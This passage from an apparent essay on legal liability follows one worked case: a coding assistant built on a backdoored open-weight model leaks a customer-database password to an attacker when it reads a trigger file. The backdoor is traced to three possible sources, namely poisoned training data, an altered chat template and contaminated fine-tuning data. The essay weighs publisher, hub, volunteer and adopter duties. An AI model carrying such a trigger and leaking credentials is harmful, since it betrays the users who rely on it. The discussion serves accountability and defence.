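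California's supreme court faced a similar problem in 1948, in *Summers v. Tice*. Two hunters had carelessly fired in the same direction, and one had hit a third man, who could not prove whose shot hit him. The court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible. But that rule depended on both hunters having been careless, and two of the three companies in the backdoor case may have done nothing wrong. The claimant would do better to argue that the seller should have tested the model or limited its access, because failing to do so can be negligent regardless of where the backdoor came from.

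A breached business in the EU gets none of the Directive's presumptions, so it too has to prove its case under ordinary national law. A contract can make this much easier. If the seller has promised to pay for any breach caused by the model, the business still has to show that the model caused the breach, but it doesn't have to show who planted the backdoor or that the seller was careless.

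## Dividing the blame for one failure

A court can decide who pays for a breach without deciding who should have prevented it. Suppose a small software company downloads an open-weight model, builds a coding assistant on it and sells the assistant to the garden centre. The assistant can read every file on the garden centre's computer and connect to any website. When it reads a file that contains a trigger, it sends the password for the customer database to an attacker.

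The flaw could have entered in three ways. Someone may have poisoned the publisher's training data, a volunteer's converted version may have included an altered chat template, or the software company may have fine-tuned the model on a contaminated dataset. The garden centre would see the same leak in each case. Lawyers and software developers have proposed several principles for deciding who should be held responsible.

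### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026) that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. He holds publishers responsible for testing and release, hubs for provenance and file integrity, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with American drink-driving laws. Drivers must stay under a blood-alcohol limit, but in many states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can also be liable if that customer causes a crash.

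*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the same idea to liability. Whoever controls a layer of an AI system would pay for failures in that layer, and a company would not be responsible for layers it cannot control, even if it is called the system's owner.

The main objection is that a party can have control without the knowledge to use it well. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, while users know their own use but may not know how the models fail. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites work by Cobbe and colleagues on the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can see little of its supply chain. This horizon usually lies just past the firms the company has contracts with. A company that downloads a free model may have no such contracts.

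But the software company could have kept the password out of the assistant's reach without knowing about a backdoor. It is therefore easier to blame for letting the assistant reach the password than for failing to remove the backdoor, which it would have had to know about first.

The principle also has to count control that a party gave up or never used. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes the worry that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their AI programs. A company that kept no logs and tested nothing should not owe less for that reason.

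### The case for blaming the publisher

The publisher chose the training data and is often the only party that has seen it. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that publishers who disclaim responsibility for products built on their models may still be liable for supplying a defective component. She also cites a case in which the US Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos in parts that other manufacturers had added to its turbines. She suggests that, by analogy, a publisher might have to act on dangers it learns about after release.

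Publishers might respond to such liability by ceasing to release weights. In a discussion of AI libel, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy warns that AI companies may be unable to get liability insurance, and that the richest could cover their own losses while new competitors could not. *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, says that competition alone may lead large companies to stop releasing models openly. The institute recommends shielding open-source developers from liability to a degree that depends on the risk.

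Choi (2026) replies in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving a model away for the public good does not excuse a publisher from taking reasonable care. His earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), compares free code with donated blood. When some American courts held suppliers strictly liable for infected blood, state legislatures limited that liability to protect the supply. Three states had such laws in 1965, and 41 had them by 1972. These laws still left blood banks liable for carelessness.

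The comparison also shows a drawback of protecting a supplier. Choi cites a critic who argues that the blood laws slowed the adoption of safer methods. A cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma, developed in the late 1960s, did not become common until the early 1980s.

Under Choi's standard, a publisher that filtered its data sensibly and still missed 250 poisoned documents might owe nothing. That reduces the threat to open releases, but it also means the garden centre could not count on the publisher for compensation.

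### The case for blaming the adopter

The software company chose the model, decided what the assistant could do and took the garden centre's money. In 2020 the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan advisory body, proposed making "final goods assemblers" liable for breaches. These are the companies that have a licence agreement with the user and do most to bring the product to market. According to Choi, the commission reasoned that users depend entirely on these companies and that liability would make them fix flaws sooner. But the proposal covered only known flaws that a company had left unpatched, so it would not cover an undiscovered backdoor.

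The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that anyone who runs a model, including a private individual running DeepSeek at home, be liable for whatever it does. Companies would not avoid liability by choosing an open model.

Mark Lemley, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*, says that under existing law, liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. The deployer may then have a claim against whoever trained the model, depending partly on how much the deployer fine-tuned it.

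Choi objects that the people who write a component often know best how it works and how it breaks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell to argue that if several parties can reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing it. So if the software company always paid, the publisher would have less reason to filter its data. Defenders of the principle can reply that the company could choose publishers with better safeguards, but only if publishers disclose those safeguards.

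### The case for blaming the hub

A hub can check a file once for everyone who will download it. Choi calls sites that host free code "code banks" and would make them liable for failing to take reasonable care. Their duties might include verifying contributors' identities, scanning for flaws and warning users when a project may be abandoned. He also cites a 2020 Atlantic Council report that urged Congress to extend the liability of final goods assemblers to operators of major code repositories.

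The usual objection is that hubs would become gatekeepers. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang consider having hubs review a model's documentation before anyone can download it. They warn that this could turn a neutral host into a publisher and would work poorly for projects that change constantly. A hub afraid of lawsuits might also refuse small or anonymous contributors and host only well-known companies.

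Choi replies that the duties can be limited to practical safeguards and factual labels. For example, a hub could label a file whose template differs from the publisher's without having to decide whether anyone meant harm. He also points to GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, which announced in 2022 that contributors would need a second proof of identity to log in. Some prominent developers threatened to abandon their projects, but nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 complied.

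This is good evidence that a hub can set rules without losing most of its contributors, but weaker evidence that it could survive being liable for every bad file it missed, because a login rule costs far less than checking more than three million model repositories.

### Volunteers who cannot pay

A volunteer who converts a model controls the conversion and is therefore accountable for it under the control principle. But a lawsuit might recover very little. Choi accepts that many volunteers have no assets worth pursuing but would still hold them to a standard of care, because the risk of being sued might discourage careless work.

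*Governing AI Agents* suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. For example, a volunteer could easily have stopped an altered template from reaching users but could not compensate hundreds of companies.

The near-disaster at XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers, suggests that fear of liability would not solve the problem. The tool's only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid. From 2021, a user called JiaT75 made helpful contributions while other accounts pressed Collin to hand over control. Collin gave JiaT75 permission to change the code in January 2023. About a year later, JiaT75 released an update with a hidden backdoor, which another volunteer noticed before it spread widely. Liability might have led Collin to quit sooner, as the attackers wanted.

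Companies that depend on volunteers could pay for some of the work. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Sharma, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop whose participants said that companies often mistakenly treat volunteer communities as service providers. They wanted companies to learn how to fund these communities. They also thought that projects keep a weak form of accountability despite their disclaimers, since users can reasonably expect a few basics, such as being able to change a default password. Copying the template from the publisher's own repository seems a similarly modest expectation.

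### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, contrast this approach with a test for negligence named after the judge Learned Hand. Under the Hand test, a party is careless if it skips a precaution for which

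B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss. For example, if a leak would cost $200,000 and has a 1% chance of happening, a precaution that reliably prevents it is worth taking if it costs less than $2,000. Calabresi and Hirschoff would not have the court do this calculation. The court would only decide which party was best placed to compare the costs and act on the result.

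The answer can depend on how popular a model is. Suppose each company would spend $50 comparing a template with the original, while the hub could build an automatic comparison for $20,000. If 1,000 companies use the file, their separate checks would cost $50,000, so it would be cheaper for the hub to check. If only 100 use it, their checks would cost $5,000, which is less than the hub would spend. But the hub could use the same program on thousands of other files, which strengthens the case for having the hub do the checking.

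These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable figures for the real costs. Holding only the party that could prevent the failure most cheaply accountable also gives everyone else an excuse to do nothing. A better version of the principle would assign each precaution separately: data filtering to the publisher, template comparison to the hub, and permissions to the company that sells the assistant.

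### Proposals to share the work

Security Boulevard recommends copying the division of duties in cloud computing, where the provider secures the machines and the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. This arrangement fits open weights less well because a cloud provider has a contract with its customers and keeps operating the service, while a model's publisher may have no contact with an adopter after the download.

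Srikumar and colleagues describe a workshop specifically on open models, held in April 2024 by GitHub and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. It produced 15 safety measures and suggested who should carry out each one. Publishers would filter training data and sign their models, hubs would moderate what they host, and application developers would add safeguards suited to each use. The proposal focused more on misuse than on backdoors. It also assigned signing only to publishers, which leaves a gap when a volunteer converts a model and breaks its signature.

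The workshop's allocations were voluntary and provisional, and there is no clear evidence that they changed anyone's practice. NVIDIA has since begun signing the models in its catalogue, but nothing shows that the workshop prompted it.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is stricter, because it requires exactly one accountable party for each activity. It works through a case close to the garden centre's, in which a hijacked chatbot exposes personal data. The model's provider is accountable for how easily an attacker can hijack the model and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for isolating its customers from each other, the application developer for restricting access to data, and the organisation that uses the chatbot for deciding which data it may reach. All four can therefore be accountable for different parts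 of the same incident.

The scheme becomes less clear when a company runs a downloaded model on rented machines. In the coalition's table, the customer is fully accountable for every layer, including the model provider's, even though the customer may never have seen the training data. The table also marks every layer as managed by the provider, which is hard to reconcile with having one accountable party.

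The coalition's guides for applying the framework to particular companies were still on its roadmap in June, according to *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026). That month the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published separate guidance for model providers. Its advice for customers, in *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, includes reading a provider's independent security assessments, which a volunteer who converts models at home is unlikely to have.

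### One leak in three versions

The password leak looks the same to the garden centre in every version, but each party had different chances to prevent it.

| Party | Version one: poisoned training data | Version two: altered template in a conversion | Version three: contaminated fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Could have searched and filtered its data, but might have missed a few hundred documents | Released a sound template, and could have offered its own signed conversion | Could not have known |
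| Volunteer | Not involved | Could have compared the template with the publisher's in minutes | Not involved |
| Hub | Could have scanned the weights, but might have missed the backdoor | Could have compared the templates automatically and shown a notice | Could have shown where the dataset came from, if it hosted the dataset |
| Software company | Could have scanned the weights, with the same limits, and restricted the assistant | Could have compared the templates and restricted the assistant | Could have checked the records and their source, and restricted the assistant |
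| Garden centre | Could have limited the assistant's access, if the product allowed it | The same | The same |

#### Version one: poisoned training data

Under the control principle, the publisher is accountable for its data and the software company for the assistant's access. The case for blaming the publisher is strongest here because nobody else could inspect the data. Under the adopter principle, the software company is accountable for everything. The hub has a good defence because it passed on exactly what the publisher uploaded, and no available scan could reliably have found the flaw. Restricting the assistant was probably the cheapest way to prevent this leak, although the publisher could have protected every adopter at once by finding the poisoned documents.

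The law comes closest to the adopter principle. The garden centre has a contract with the software company but not with the publisher, and the publisher's licence probably stops the software company from passing the cost on to the publisher. If the software company's own contract also excludes liability, the garden centre may have to bear the whole loss, an outcome that none of the principles supports.

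#### Version two: an altered template

Suppose the volunteer copied the template from another conversion without noticing that someone had altered it. Under the control principle, the volunteer is responsible for the template, the hub for what it displayed about the file, and the company for choosing the file and giving the assistant access. The publisher has done nothing wrong, so an argument based on its knowledge of the training does not apply. The adopter principle again assigns all the blame to the company.

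The hub principle applies most strongly here because a simple comparison would have exposed the change. If many companies use the file, the hub can check it with the least effort; otherwise, the software company can.

The volunteer and the hub face much less legal risk. The EU's security rules generally do not cover unpaid conversions or hosting alone, but from December 2027 a company selling the assistant there will have to examine even its free components. In the United States, Choi would hold both the volunteer and the hub to a standard of reasonable care, but the garden centre's purely financial loss would still be an obstacle to a claim.

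#### Version three: contaminated fine-tuning data

The software company introduced the flaw in training, so it is accountable under the control and adopter principles. The usual argument against publishers also applies to the company, because only it had access to the training records. It could also have prevented the leak more easily than anyone else, by checking its data supplier or restricting the assistant. A hub that hosted the dataset might share some blame for not showing who made it.

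*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) similarly argues that when someone downstream removes a model's safeguards, the developer's liability should shrink and that of the altered model's users should grow. The same reasoning applies to a contaminated dataset, although that is a different kind of change.

Here the law is mostly consistent with the principles. One difference is that light fine-tuning would not make the company the model's provider under the EU's AI Act. The company would still be liable as the seller of the assistant. If it bought the dataset, it might recover some of the cost of the failure from the supplier, depending on their contract.

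### Where the principles agree and disagree

Anyone who planted the flaw on purpose is to blame under every principle, even if nobody can identify or sue them. In all three versions, the software company is also to blame for selling an assistant that could read a password and send it anywhere. The argument for blaming the publisher is that it knew how the model was trained, and the argument for blaming the hub is that it could inspect the files. Neither excuses the company, because the publisher did not know what this assistant could reach and the hub could not inspect the permissions in someone else's product.

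Once a party learns of the backdoor, it should warn the others. A publisher or hub can usually do this with little effort, and the software company knows who its customers are. Failing to detect the backdoor earlier may be forgivable, but staying silent after finding it is much harder to defend.

The principles conflict over an honest publisher that missed poisoned text, and over how to divide the blame for an altered template. Part of the conflict is about the purpose of blame. If the aim is to prevent the next leak, the case for making the hub compare templates is strong, because one check protects many adopters. If the aim is to compensate the garden centre, the software company is a better party to hold liable than the volunteer, because it earns money from the assistant and may be able to buy insurance. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect that no single liability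 rule will suit every use of AI and every kind of harm.

### When nobody can find the source

Investigators may be unable to tell which version of events is true, especially if the company has deleted the original files. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the resulting "nobody's fault" situation, in which a product's maker blames its supplier and the supplier blames how the maker used the model.

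*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, under which each contributor pays a share of the clean-up unless it can show it should not. Applied to models, this rule would give publishers, maintainers and adopters a reason to keep records that could clear them. It would be harsh on a volunteer who had done nothing wrong but kept no records.

The paper's other example is the American vaccine injury fund, which gets its money from a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards are settlements, which the government pays without concluding that a vaccine caused the injury. A similar levy on paid AI products could compensate the garden centre without proof of where the backdoor came from, and the volunteer would pay nothing. But if every seller paid the same rate, a company that kept passwords away from its assistant would pay as much as one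 that did not.
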